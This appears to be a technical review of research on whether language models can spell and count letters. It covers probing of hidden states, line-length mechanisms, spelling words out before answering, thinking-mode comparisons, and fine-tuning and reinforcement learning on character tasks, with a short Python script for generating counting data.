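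The table gives average probe accuracy, in percentage points above the floor that simple predictors reach from the word's length and letters alone.

| Property | Floor | On the word, no question | End of sentence, no question | End of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 45.7% | +50.8 | +43.6 | +53.7 |
| Last letter | 54.7% | +31.4 | +11.5 | +35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 44.2% | +16.5 | +8.4 | +28.3 |
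| Word length | 36.3% | +0.3 | +2.9 | +19.3 |

All 16 models stored the three letter properties with the word. About 70% of this signal was already in the token embeddings. The share was 73% for the last letter, 82% for the most frequent letter and 53% to 56% for the first letter.

These are shares of different totals, so they need not contradict *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, in which the first letter was the easiest to read from the embedding. About 55% of 50.8 points is 28 points, while 73% of 31.4 is 23.

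The score for the last letter may also be too high. The test words were new to the probe, but it may have seen some of their tokens in training. A probe that has learned that words ending in the token "ing" end in g can get a new "-ing" word right without using any information about letters. This may partly explain why linear probes worked here, while *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* needed a non-linear probe to extract letters from single-token embeddings.

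Asking the question added a second signal at the end of the prompt. This signal was larger in larger models for four tasks: naming the last letter, the most frequent letter, the letter at a given position, and the letter before another one. For the last letter, each tenfold increase in parameters added 12.6 points to the difference the question made. The growth came entirely from the second half of the network. The signal stored with the word didn't grow reliably with model size.

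In Qwen3 0.6B, the last letter was harder to read at the end of the question (25.7 points above the floor) than on the word itself (30.7). In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it was easier to read at the end of the question (43.4) than on the word (34.4). Larger models seem to improve more by making spelling available on request than by storing more of it.

The probe for the last letter gained much more signal when the prompt asked for that letter than when it asked something else about the word, such as its length. For the most frequent letter, though, a different question had nearly as large an effect as the matching one (38% against 40%), so part of that signal may come from any question about characters.

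The researchers don't claim to know what produces the late signal. The network may compute the answer at that stage, combine information from several tokens, or rewrite existing information in a form that a linear probe can read. The researchers make no causal claim, because they never changed a hidden state to see how it affected the answer.

### How a probe can find the count without any counting

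Letter counts were much harder to probe fairly than first or last letters, because balancing the true counts makes word length a clue to the answer.

The researchers behind *Character Information in Language Models* found this in their own first set of questions, where the probes beat the floor in only 2 of the 16 models. They then matched the lengths and found two more shortcuts. About half of the questions with an answer of 3 asked about the letter e, and a word with no repeated letters can only have a count of 1. The final version used words of six to nine letters with exactly two repeats, and also balanced the letter asked about. The table shows how well each fact alone predicts the count:

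| Fact about the question | Lengths matched | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | 27% | 25% |
| Number of repeated letters | 59% | 27% |
| Letter asked about | 46% | 22% |
| Floor (best simple predictor) | 61% | 40% |

On the final version, with three solved examples in the prompt, probes scored above the floor in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 points. So the hidden states contain some information about the count.

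The same problem affects the probes in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which used words grouped by how many times a letter appears and apparently not matched for length. The paper doesn't report how accurate the simple predictors are on these words, and a probe accuracy above 80% is much less impressive if they reach 65% than if they reach 35%. Rare letters also raise the average accuracy. Too few English words contain two q's, so a probe for q presumably had to choose only between 0 and 1, where guessing is right half the time.

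The paper left out a standard check, which is to give every word a random label and see whether the probe can learn those labels too. It argues that memorization can't help because the test words are new. That reasonably addresses memorization, but a probe can still apply what it has learned about word length to new words. *Character Information in Language Models* also skips the random-label check, but its baselines account for length.

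Another, less important objection is that the counting prompts name the letter before the word, so the hidden states on the word might already reflect the question. *Character Information in Language Models* tested this order with other letter questions and found that putting the question first changed the word's hidden states no more than replacing "The word" with "In the word" did.

The late signal grew reliably with model size on the four letter tasks, but not on the final counting questions. On those questions, the probes were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, in both the smallest and largest models. This gap is the best estimate here of how often a model encodes the right count but doesn't give it as the answer, and it is far smaller than the difference between 33% and 80%. Even 10 points may be too high, because each probe learned from hundreds of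 labeled examples and the model saw three.

Recovering the number of l's in "parallel" with a probe is therefore not enough to show that the model "knows" it. The claim is better supported for first and last letters, although none of these studies shows that the model uses the same signal the probe reads.

### Lengths that models compute and use

Researchers have shown that models both store and use information about the length of a text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten with its space and period, for a total of 52, so the model should start a new line.

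The network works this out in three stages:

- Each token's embedding reflects how many characters the token has. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count for the current line. They start from a rough estimate of about four characters per token and correct it for longer or shorter tokens.
- The hidden states at earlier line breaks hold the width of the previous lines. Other heads compare that width with the current count. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the limit, and together they give the number of characters left.
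- Later layers compare this number with the length of the likely next word.

Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the stored count with the average pattern for a different count, without changing the text, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Erasing the count did serious damage only where the next token was a line break. The studies of letter counts lack this kind of evidence.

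The mechanism can also fail predictably. In listings of changes to program code, "@@" marks where to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next one properly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

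A similar mechanism exists in Llama 3.1 70B. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked the model for sentences of a fixed length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". They found three attention heads that respond more strongly as the end approaches. When they replaced the hidden states that store the target length with those from a prompt with a shorter target, the model favored the final word at the earlier position.

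The prompt need not state the target length. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that the third would be equally long, and it stored that length at the marks that closed the strings. Replacing the hidden states at those marks with ones from shorter strings made the model end the third string early. The same heads were also active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, haikus and table cells, but for most of these uses that activity is the only evidence, with no intervention to test it.

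Both studies refute the idea that a model can't compute anything about characters because it receives tokens, though neither is about counting a particular letter. Training text contains many wrapped lines, which a model predicts better if it tracks length, but far fewer cases where the number of r's in a word helps to predict what comes next. Counting letters also requires more precision. Gurnee and colleagues' probes for the character count had a typical error of five characters, which is tolerable near the end of a long line but useless for counting the letters of "parallel".

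A model can also store a length and still perform poorly. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found that Llama 3.1 8B missed the correct line break by 13.5 characters on average, although it too represents the character count internally. When they trained it to store the count more cleanly, without correcting its line breaks, the error fell to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct breaks reduced it to 4.6.

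Besides making the representation cleaner, training evidently changed something else that the model needed. In a second task, with questions such as which month is four months after June, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved part of the hidden states back into the original model, accuracy reached just 37.3%.

### A direct test for letter counts

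A researcher with an open model could test letter counts the way Gurnee and colleagues tested line lengths. "Parallel" and "needless" each have eight letters, five of them distinct, but "parallel" has three l's and "needless" has one. The researcher would first train a probe on other words to read the number of l's from the model's hidden state. They would then ask the model about "needless" and replace only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads with the same part from "parallel".

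If the answer changed from 1 to 3, and replacing a random part of the same size didn't have that effect, the model would be using the stored count. If the answer stayed at 1 over many such pairs, the probe would probably be detecting information that the model doesn't use when it counts. The test works only on a model that usually answers such questions correctly, because if a model always answers "1", its answers can't show which information it uses.

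## Repair by spelling the word out before answering

A model that spells "parallel" correctly but miscounts its l's in a direct answer can often count them correctly if it writes out the letters first. This is the easiest repair to try because it only changes what the model writes before its answer and leaves the model and tokenizer as they are.

### The procedure on one word

A tester can ask for it in three sentences:

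```text
Write the word "parallel" with one letter per line, and number the lines.
After each letter, write how many l's there have been so far.
Give the total only after the last line.
```

A correct response contains this list and then repeats the last number, 3, as the answer:

| Line | Letter | l's so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | 0 |
| 2 | a | 0 |
| 3 | r | 0 |
| 4 | a | 0 |
| 5 | l | 1 |
| 6 | l | 2 |
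| 7 | e | 2 |
| 8 | l | 3 |

The word "parallel" may be a single token in the question, but in the list each letter has its own token, and the running count is part of the text that the model continues. To write line 6, the model only has to produce the next letter and add 1 + 1, which it does in separate forward passes. A direct answer requires it to process the whole word in one pass, while a longer word gets a longer list and therefore more passes.

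The running count matters because separate letters alone don't make counting easy, as Zhang and colleagues found with long strings of a's and b's.

The model has to give the total last, because letters it spells out after giving a number can't affect that number.

The same list helps with other operations. The model can find the e on line 7, or read from line 8 up to line 1 to get the word backwards. To insert an x after every l, it can copy the letters, add the x's and join the result, although models sometimes write a familiar word instead of the exact letters when they join them.

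### A wrong spelling and a wrong tally

The procedure can fail at either of its two steps. These invented lists both end in the wrong answer, 2:

| Line | Wrong spelling | l's so far | Wrong tally | l's so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | 0 | p | 0 |
| 2 | a | 0 | a | 0 |
| 3 | r | 0 | r | 0 |
| 4 | a | 0 | a | 0 |
| 5 | l | 1 | l | 1 |
| 6 | e | 1 | l | 1 |
| 7 | l | 2 | e | 1 |
| 8 | – | – | l | 2 |

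In the first list, the model drops an l and then counts the seven remaining letters correctly. In the second, it spells the word correctly but doesn't raise the tally on line 6. From a direct answer of "2", the tester couldn't tell which mistake the model had made.

More careful counting can't correct a wrong spelling. Asking several times may help if the model made a chance error, but not if it has learned the wrong letters. A tally error is easier to deal with. The tester can ask the model to number only the matching letters (l1, l2, l3), so that it has fewer numbers to copy from line to line.

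### Reasoning compared with other remedies

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, compared written reasoning with several other ways to improve counting. They tested GPT-4o and eight open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, all now outdated, on 500 randomly chosen English words. The four tasks were counting how often a letter occurs in a word, checking whether the word contains a string such as "raw", giving the word's length and counting its different letters.

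In one example, Llama 3 8B answered directly that "confusable" has two a's. When asked to reason first, it spelled the word out as "c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e" and correctly answered that it has one. It did not number the letters or keep a running count, but there is little need to when a word has only one a.

With a plain question, GPT-4o counted letters correctly 82.4% of the time, and the open models 27.2% to 60.8%. These scores are worse than they look. The questions only ask about letters that occur in the word, and the average correct answer is 1.22. If a share p of the answers are 1 and the others are at least 2, the average must be at least

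p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

So p is at least 2 − 1.22, or 0.78, and always answering "1" would score at least 78%, more than any of the open models and only a little less than GPT-4o. The open models must often have given a different number for a letter that occurs once. The plural in "How many a's" may have suggested a larger answer.

Xu and Ma also tested three explanations for the failures and rejected all of them. To test the first, tokenization, they shuffled or replaced letters, put dashes, spaces or commas between them, and gave the models words as single-character tokens. No change helped every model, and single-character tokens gave similar or worse results.

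Xu and Ma's result doesn't rule out the tokenizer as a cause. When most answers are 1, a model's score depends heavily on how often it answers "1", whatever the input. Zheng and colleagues did find a gain from single-character tokens when they asked about the most common letter in each string. Xu and Ma also don't report combining separated letters with written reasoning, the combination that produced Zhang and colleagues' largest gains.

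The second explanation was that models have had too little practice with characters. Xu and Ma spelled out movie reviews and tweets letter by letter and found that the models could still judge the writer's feelings almost as well. But this requires turning letters into words, which nearly all the models in CUTE could do, whereas counting the l's in "parallel" requires getting from a word to its letters.

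The third came from a theoretical result that links a model's ability to count to the size of its embeddings and predicts more errors in words with many different letters. Xu and Ma held word length fixed and found no clear effect of the number of different letters on GPT-4o or Llama 3. Both models did worse as words grew beyond about ten letters, as in other studies of length.

Of the remedies Xu and Ma tried, written reasoning gave the most consistent improvement. An ordinary chain of thought and three more elaborate methods all helped on every task. GPT-4o came close to 100%, which it couldn't have done by repeating a common answer. The best method overall was self-consistency, in which the model writes several chains of thought and the most frequent answer is chosen. Xu and Ma used five chains and found no clear benefit from more.

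Solved examples in the prompt were less reliable. They helped the open models count a letter but made GPT-4o and most of the open models worse at finding strings and counting different letters.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, helped with two tasks out of four. Xu and Ma trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on 10,000 examples of each:

| Llama 3 8B trained on | Count a letter | Find a string | Word length | Count different letters |
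|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 34.6% | 58.2% | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| Counting a letter | 70.4% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 35.0% |
| Finding a string | 30.6% | 58.3% | 76.2% | 31.4% |
| Word length | 28.2% | 56.6% | 74.2% | 22.8% |
| Counting different letters | 45.0% | 56.4% | 39.4% | 87.2% |

Training doubled the score for counting a letter to 70.4%, but a model that always answered "1" would score higher. Training also made the model much worse at counting different letters. Xu and Ma conclude that reasoning is the more efficient repair. Their comparison doesn't fully separate training from reasoning, because the training examples also contained written reasoning, so the trained models were learning a version of the same procedure.

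The wording of the question can greatly change a single model's accuracy, although Xu and Ma conclude that it doesn't matter, since no rewording helped consistently. In their tests, Llama 3 counted letters correctly 24.6% of the time when asked how many "can be found" in a word, and 55.4% when asked "Can you count" them. Xu and Ma suggest that models sometimes start reasoning without being told to, and some wordings may encourage this. A tester who compares two models should use the same wording for both.

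### From prompts to models trained to reason

Someone who types "How many r's are in strawberry?" usually doesn't know that the model needs a chain of thought, and so doesn't ask for one. Developers dealt with this by training models to reason without being asked. They give a model problems whose answers a program can check, then reward the chains of thought that lead to correct answers. The model learns to write intermediate steps by default, even for questions that look easy.

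OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first widely used model of this kind. Xu and Ma point out that their results fit its approach, but they didn't test o1. Johnson and Hyland-Wood got the correct answer for "strawberry" from o1-preview, but a single result on the most famous test word is weak evidence of how well o1 counted letters in general.

Many later models offer reasoning as a setting. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 4 can answer with or without it, using the same parameters. Comparing a model's answers in the two modes is a fairer test of reasoning than comparing o1 with GPT-4o, which differ in other ways too.

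### Turning thinking mode on and off

In SyntaxBench, Larni and colleagues found that models correctly gave the length of English words with six or more tokens 75% of the time with thinking mode on and 46.2% of the time with it off. Differences between the models may explain part of the gain, because the researchers ran some only with thinking mode and others only without it.

Only two models allow a direct comparison. A third, DeepSeek-R1-32B, always reasons, and its "non-thinking" runs only stopped recording the reasoning. The table gives the scores of the other two on English words, after four solved examples:

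| Task | Gemma4-31B: off | On | Qwen3.6-27B: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String length | 94.5% | 94.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Containing a letter | 98.8% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Palindromes | 92.2% | 92.0% | 94.2% | 88.0% |
| Longest string | 97.0% | 97.0% | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| Number of edits | 39.0% | 44.5% | 32.0% | 31.5% |

Thinking mode made almost no difference to Gemma on the first four tasks. Larni and colleagues conclude that its reasoning added nothing useful. A simpler explanation is that Gemma did no reasoning, since their log shows that it averaged zero thinking tokens on every task. The log may be wrong, because it also shows zero on several tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that they ran only in thinking mode. Either way, the result is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help.

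Qwen's results on palindromes are more surprising. These scores combine words and random strings:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| One | 0.899 | 0.819 |
| Four | 0.952 | 0.886 |

Thinking mode improved Qwen's accuracy when the prompt contained no examples but lowered it when examples were included. With four examples, Qwen answered 53 fewer of the 800 questions correctly with thinking on. The published odds ratio of 27.5 implies that it got 55 questions right only with thinking off and 2 only with thinking on, so chance can't explain the loss. Nearly all the new errors came from failing to recognize real palindromes. Qwen identified 90.75% of the real palindromes with thinking off and 77.25% with it on.

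Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with an easy decision, but then it should also have lowered accuracy without examples. The examples may be the problem, because they apparently show a question followed only by its answer, which could lead the model to reason less. Qwen's accuracy in thinking mode also fell on three of the other four tasks as examples were added, and rose only on string length. The paper doesn't report how much Qwen wrote in each condition, which would help to show which explanation is right.

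Some accuracy losses in thinking mode are unrelated to how a model handles letters. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 85.0% on palindromes with four examples, down from 95.0% with none. But 14.8% of its responses contained no readable answer, and almost all the rest were correct. Testers should count missing answers separately from wrong ones.

### What the written count adds

Two studies from September 2026 examine counting when every item is already visible, so that spelling can't be the cause of an error.

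Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed models 20 to 60 letters, one per message, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. In a typical sequence of 40, one target appeared 22 times and the other 18. After the last letter, each model answered once directly and once after thinking, given the same preceding messages each time. The seven models were fairly small, using at most 12 billion parameters for each token.

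The direct answers were close to guessing and got worse as the sequences grew longer. To see why, Xue and colleagues estimated how strongly a letter at each position influenced the answer. An exact count gives every letter equal weight. The direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters and very little on the middle of the sequence. With thinking mode on, the weights became nearly equal and the answers improved.

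As the thinking models answered, their attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last. In the examples that Xue and colleagues examined, the models had already gone through the letters while reasoning and written down counts. They then drew on those counts for the final answer.

This supports the idea that the written count replaces one that the model never formed. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved it. They chose the examples as illustrations and didn't alter a written count to see whether the answer changed. The format also differs from an ordinary question about a word, because other text separates the letters.

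Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, provide the missing kind of evidence, although their models count short records scattered through a long text instead of letters. They found that Qwen3-8B and the small model Gemma 4 E4B both took the total from the list they had written. After Qwen3-8B had written its list of records, they erased its hidden states for the original text, and it still gave the correct total 97% of the time, the same as before. When they erased the hidden states for the list, accuracy fell to 1%. Gemma's accuracy stayed at 70% without the text and fell to 15% without the list.

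The models also track their place internally, so the written list is only part of the mechanism. Shan and colleagues used lists without numbers and copied the hidden state from the end of one item to the end of the item before it. When they copied the state from the sixth item to the fifth, for example, the model tended to skip the sixth item and write the seventh. This happened in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma. Numbering the lines of a spelled word should make a skipped letter easier to notice, though neither study tests this.

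Shan and colleagues also trained two small networks from scratch to count three chosen characters in 256-character passages of scrambled Shakespeare. Each character was a separate token, and the correct count was between 1 and 10. The networks had the same design and amount of training, but the one that listed every match before answering reached 95% accuracy, while the one that answered directly reached 21%. So without written steps, it may not be enough to separate the letters or even to train a network specifically to count them. However, counting letters in a single word is much easier, and a larger network might do better.

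### When counts and texts grow

Written reasoning raises the number of items that a model can count, but doesn't remove the limit. Shan and colleagues tested twelve pairs of thinking and non-thinking models. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100% when there were 3 records to count, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Averaged over all counts up to 20 and lengths up to 20,000 tokens, thinking improved accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

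Thinking helped some models less when the text was long. With five records in 1,000 tokens, it raised Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy from 36.7% to 100%, but in 20,000 tokens, only from 33.3% to 43.3%. Ministral 3 8B gained more at the longer length, rising from 16.7% to 70%.

Shan and colleagues explain the decline with a simple approximation. If a model fails to find the next record with probability γ, and the failures are independent, it counts N records correctly with probability

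(1 − γ)^N

With γ at 1%, the model gets 97% of three-record questions right and 82% of twenty-record questions. If a longer text raises γ to 5%, those figures fall to 86% and 36%. The same arithmetic applies to spelling. A model that gets 1% of lines wrong would complete the eight lines for "parallel" without an error 92% of the time, but a list of 40 letters only 67% of the time.

SyntaxBench's hardest task, copying the text between two character positions, takes this much further. The English documents average 2,128 characters and the random-string documents average 3,593. GPT-OSS-20B in thinking mode had the best score with four solved examples, 6.75%, and scored 7.4% with none. About 21% of its four-example responses contained no usable answer, but counting all of those as correct would raise its score to only 28%.

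The models may not have tried numbering the characters, so their low scores don't show that the method fails. DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote an average of 381 thinking tokens on this task, far too few to list the characters of most of the documents. A complete list might not have fitted anyway, because at three tokens per character, a document of 3,593 characters needs about 10,800 tokens, and the test allowed 8,192.

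### The cost in tokens and time

A direct answer to a counting question can be a single token. The list for "parallel" takes about 40, assuming five tokens for each of its eight lines. Models trained to reason usually write more than that. These are the averages for DeepSeek-R1-32B in SyntaxBench, with four solved examples:

| Task | Thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Containing a letter | 202 | 99.4% |
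| Palindromes | 228 | 85.0% |
| String length | 274 | 96.2% |
| Longest string | 328 | 99.8% |
| Text between two positions | 381 | 0.2% |
| Number of edits | 1,555 | 37.5% |

The model spent the most tokens on a task it usually got wrong, so a long chain of thought does not indicate a correct answer. In Xue and colleagues' test, the amount of reasoning grew markedly with the number of letters in all seven models, and fell only slightly when one letter led by a wider margin.

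Each token requires another forward pass, and the passes must run one after another, so time grows with the length of the reasoning. Larni and colleagues don't report times. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, 274 tokens would take about 5 seconds and 1,555 would take about 31. In 2024, o1-preview took 22 seconds on "strawberry", which falls within that range.

A developer also has to allow enough tokens for the reasoning. Xu and Ma limited responses to 128 tokens, which is enough to spell most words but could cut off a long explanation before the answer. Xue and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens and made the model answer when it reached the limit.

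The model has to spell the word out again for every question, because writing out the letters doesn't change its parameters. Xue and colleagues tested whether practice within a conversation could help. Their models played ten counting games in a row with thinking mode off, and were told after each game whether their answer was right. Over the ten games, the models' direct answers got worse and their confidence in them rose.

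## Repair by training on character tasks

Training, unlike written reasoning, changes a model's parameters, so the model might learn to count the l's in "parallel" in a direct answer, or to spell the word out without being asked. Character tasks are well suited to training because a few lines of code can produce millions of questions with correct answers, without human labeling.

It is harder to tell whether a model trained on such data has learned a procedure that works on any word or only enough facts to handle words similar to the training examples.

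### Making the data

The program needs a list of words. It picks a word and an operation, computes the answer from the string itself, and inserts the question into a template. This version does so for counting:

```python
import random
import tiktoken

enc = tiktoken.get_encoding("o200k_base")
random.seed(0)

# words: a list of lowercase English words
whole = [w for w in words if len(w) >= 6 and len(enc.encode(" " + w)) == 1]
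test = random.sample(whole, 300)
stems = {w[:5] for w in test}
train = [w for w in words if w[:5] not in stems]

asks = ["How many times does {c} occur in {w}?",
        "Count the letter {c} in the word {w}."]

def example(w, c, worked):
    n, lines = 0, []
    for i, x in enumerate(w, 1):
        n += x == c
        lines.append(f"{i} {x} {n}")
    answer = "\n".join(lines + [str(n)]) if worked else str(n)
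    return random.choice(asks).format(c=c, w=w), answer
```

The line that builds `train` drops every word that shares its first five letters with a test word, because related words could expose the model to the test word's token. If "parallel" is a test word and "parallels" stays in the training data, the tokenizer may split "parallels" into " parallel" and "s". The model would then train on a token that the test is meant to keep new.

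A letter picked at random is usually absent from the word, so a model could do well by learning to answer "0". Like test questions, training examples should balance the true counts and put the word sometimes after a space and sometimes after a quotation mark.

The last argument of `example` chooses between a bare answer, such as "3", and a worked answer, the numbered list with a running count. Training on bare answers has to teach the model to count in a single forward pass. With worked answers, the model learns to spell the word out by habit, and it still relies on that step to count.

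### SpellingBee, a small recipe with worked answers

Karpathy's nanochat, an open project for training a small chat model from scratch, includes a data generator of the second kind, called SpellingBee. A documentation page, *Task Implementations*, reproduces parts of its code. For "parallel", the central part of a training answer looks like this:

```text
parallel:p,a,r,a,l,l,e,l

1:p
2:a
3:r
4:a
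5:l hit! count=1
6:l hit! count=2
7:e
8:l hit! count=3
```

The answer then repeats the count with a line of Python. The question templates are in seven languages, including Korean and German, but only the text around the word changes with the language.

In a companion task, SimpleSpelling, the model only has to spell the word. According to a comment in the code, spelling is the hard part of counting because the model has to learn which letters each token contains. Much of a SpellingBee answer is counting and set phrases, so SimpleSpelling gives more spelling practice for the same number of tokens.

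All the worked answers are correct, so a model trained on them gets no examples of correcting a mistake. The same comment suggests adding small errors in a later version so that the model can learn to recover from them.

### Training GPT-4o to count one letter

Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, used bare answers. They took 7,790 words from a public list of English words, with word lengths evenly represented, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each word and its number of r's. They then tested the model on another 7,790 words. They also trained separate copies to count a's and m's. The table gives the share of test words that each copy got wrong:

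| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Each copy of the model made about 95% fewer errors on the letter it practiced. The tokenizer stayed the same, so a model can count letters in a direct answer even though its tokens don't show them individually.

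Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains and could then work out the count for a new word. If so, a test on new words is less demanding than it sounds. Most new words consist of tokens that also occur in the training words, so a model could succeed by memorizing the number of r's in each token.

That can't explain the results for other letters. A list of r counts contains no information about where the m's are, yet training on r removed 86% of the errors in counting m's. The model must already have had some information about the m's and learned to use it better. It may also have learned which counts are most likely. If GPT-4o often answered "1" for words without an m, training on r could have corrected that error. The paper doesn't break the errors down by answer, so its results can't separate the two effects.

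The letter a is an exception. Training on r removed only 3% of the errors on a, and training on m removed none, although training on a reduced errors on both r and m. Conde and colleagues don't explain this. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o started with less information about the a's in its tokens, since Kaushal and Mahowald's probes detected most vowels less reliably than the easiest consonants.

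The main figure is open to some doubt because the paper reports exactly 1,188 errors for the original GPT-4o on both its first sample of words and the test words. Two separate samples of that size would match exactly only about 1% of the time, so both results probably come from the same words, and it is unclear which words were used in training. The transfer to m doesn't depend on this, because that copy was never trained to count m's.

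### What character tasks did for Olmo 3

The most informative comparison comes from *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which converted Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model from the Allen Institute for AI, into a byte-level model also called Bolmo. To encourage the model to learn about characters, the team added about 75 million tokens of character tasks, roughly 0.04% of the total, to a training mix of about 172 billion tokens.

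The CUTE benchmark's code generated the training tasks from a list of 150,000 English words that excluded all of CUTE's test words. The tasks included spelling words and reversing, swapping, deleting and substituting letters.

A gain on CUTE could then have come from either the new data or the switch to bytes. To separate the two, Minixhofer and colleagues also trained the original subword Olmo 3 further on the same mix, including the character tasks. They trained this version, labeled "CT" for continued training, on 39.3 billion tokens, the same number they used to train the whole of Bolmo.

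| | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 CT | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Subword tokens | Subword tokens | Bytes |
| Further training with character tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| CUTE | 56.9% | 72.9% | 78.6% |
| EXECUTE (eight languages) | 55.1% | 69.2% | 71.6% |
| Code | 39.5% | 37.8% | 40.7% |
| Math | 55.3% | 49.8% | 48.9% |

On CUTE, further training raised the subword model's score by 16.0 points, and the byte-level model scored another 5.7 points higher. The training therefore accounts for about three quarters of the 21.7-point difference between the original subword model and the byte-level model. On EXECUTE, it accounts for 14.1 of 16.5 points, or 85%.

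The amount of practice behind this was small. Training covered less than a quarter of the mix, so if the character tasks were evenly spread, Olmo 3 CT saw only about 17 million tokens of them:

75 million × 39.3 ÷ 172 ≈ 17 million

The 16-point gain on CUTE came from the further training as a whole, and Minixhofer and colleagues don't report a version of Olmo 3 trained on the same mix without the character tasks. But the further training lowered most of the other scores, so ordinary text is unlikely to have produced the gain.

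The share due to bytes is less certain. A complete comparison needs four models:

| | Without character tasks | With character tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | 56.9% (no further training) | 72.9% |
| Bytes | No score reported | 78.6% |

Minixhofer and colleagues give no figure for a byte-level model trained without the character tasks, but they write that such models did not acquire the skill in this short training. If such a model scored no higher than the original Olmo 3, bytes alone added nothing, and the 5.7 points appeared only when bytes were combined with the character data. The data would then account for between three quarters and nearly all of the gain, depending on which change is counted first. Bolmo may also have seen slightly more character tasks than Olmo 3 CT, because it had a preparatory stage of 9.8 billion tokens to train the parts that read and write bytes.

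Three older byte-level models of similar size, trained from scratch by other groups, scored 50.8% to 54.2% on CUTE, all below the original Olmo 3. But byte-level models can score much higher with different training, and those of Wang and colleagues exceeded 99% on the same benchmark.

### What Olmo 3 may have learned

Keeping CUTE's words out of the training list rules out memorized answers to the test questions. But a list of 150,000 English words almost certainly includes plurals and other forms of the test's 1,000 words, so the model could still practice on related words. The same code produced the training tasks and the test, which made the questions familiar too. Some of the 16 points may also come from following CUTE's strict answer format more reliably.

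The published comparison gives only the average over all the tasks, without a score for each. Inserting a letter, the task with the lowest scores in the original CUTE results, isn't among the training tasks that the paper names, so a large gain on it would suggest that Olmo 3 CT had learned to use letters in a way it hadn't practiced.

The results in other languages are better evidence of general learning. All the character tasks were in English, which is one of the eight languages in EXECUTE. If the average weights the languages equally, English alone would have had to rise by about 113 points (8 × 14.1) to raise the average by 14.1. That is impossible, so other languages must have improved too.

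Practice in English can't have taught the model which letters are inside a Russian token, but it could have taught the model how to swap or delete characters it already had access to. The model often has that access in Chinese, where a token holds little more than one character. Minixhofer and colleagues conclude that the model gained generalizable knowledge about the characters in words. The results also fit a narrower reading, that the model got better at the operations and the question format without learning more about spelling in the other languages.

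The further training lowered Olmo 3 CT's scores by 5.5 points in math and 1.7 in code. Minixhofer and colleagues blame a narrower mix of text and a training procedure that didn't suit the model. That is more plausible than blaming the character tasks, which made up less than 0.05% of the data. Still, a developer who adds such tasks to a finished model should measure its other abilities before and after.

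### Rewarding correct answers

Developers can also train a model on letter tasks with reinforcement learning, the method used to train reasoning models. This method rewards the model for its own correct answers instead of giving it answers to imitate.

In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model from 2024, with GRPO. This reinforcement learning method has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their benchmark has ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean, and a generator that can supply training questions for them.

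Training with a reward only for correct answers raised the average over all ten tasks from 11.7% to 16.1%. Training with a reward that also distinguished between better and worse wrong answers raised it to 20.4%. If the correct count is 3, for example, such a reward could give more credit for 2 than for 9. Asking the original model to reason step by step raised the average only to 13.7%.

The gains varied widely between tasks. These scores compare the original model with the version trained on the finer reward:

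| TASE task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the parts of a word or character, such as letters | 20.6% | 32.3% |
| Joining parts or taking them apart | 17.3% | 26.2% |
| Counting how often an item occurs in a text | 23.9% | 49.9% |
| Measuring a sentence or writing one of a set length | 4.9% | 27.2% |
| Restoring look-alike characters | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Reordering a list so that no neighbors stay together | 0.2% | 0.2% |

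The last row suggests a limit of the method. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same question, so it learns little when nearly all of them fail. The original model scored 0.2% on about 3,000 questions, or about five correct answers. Fine-tuning the model on correct examples first would give GRPO some successes to learn from.

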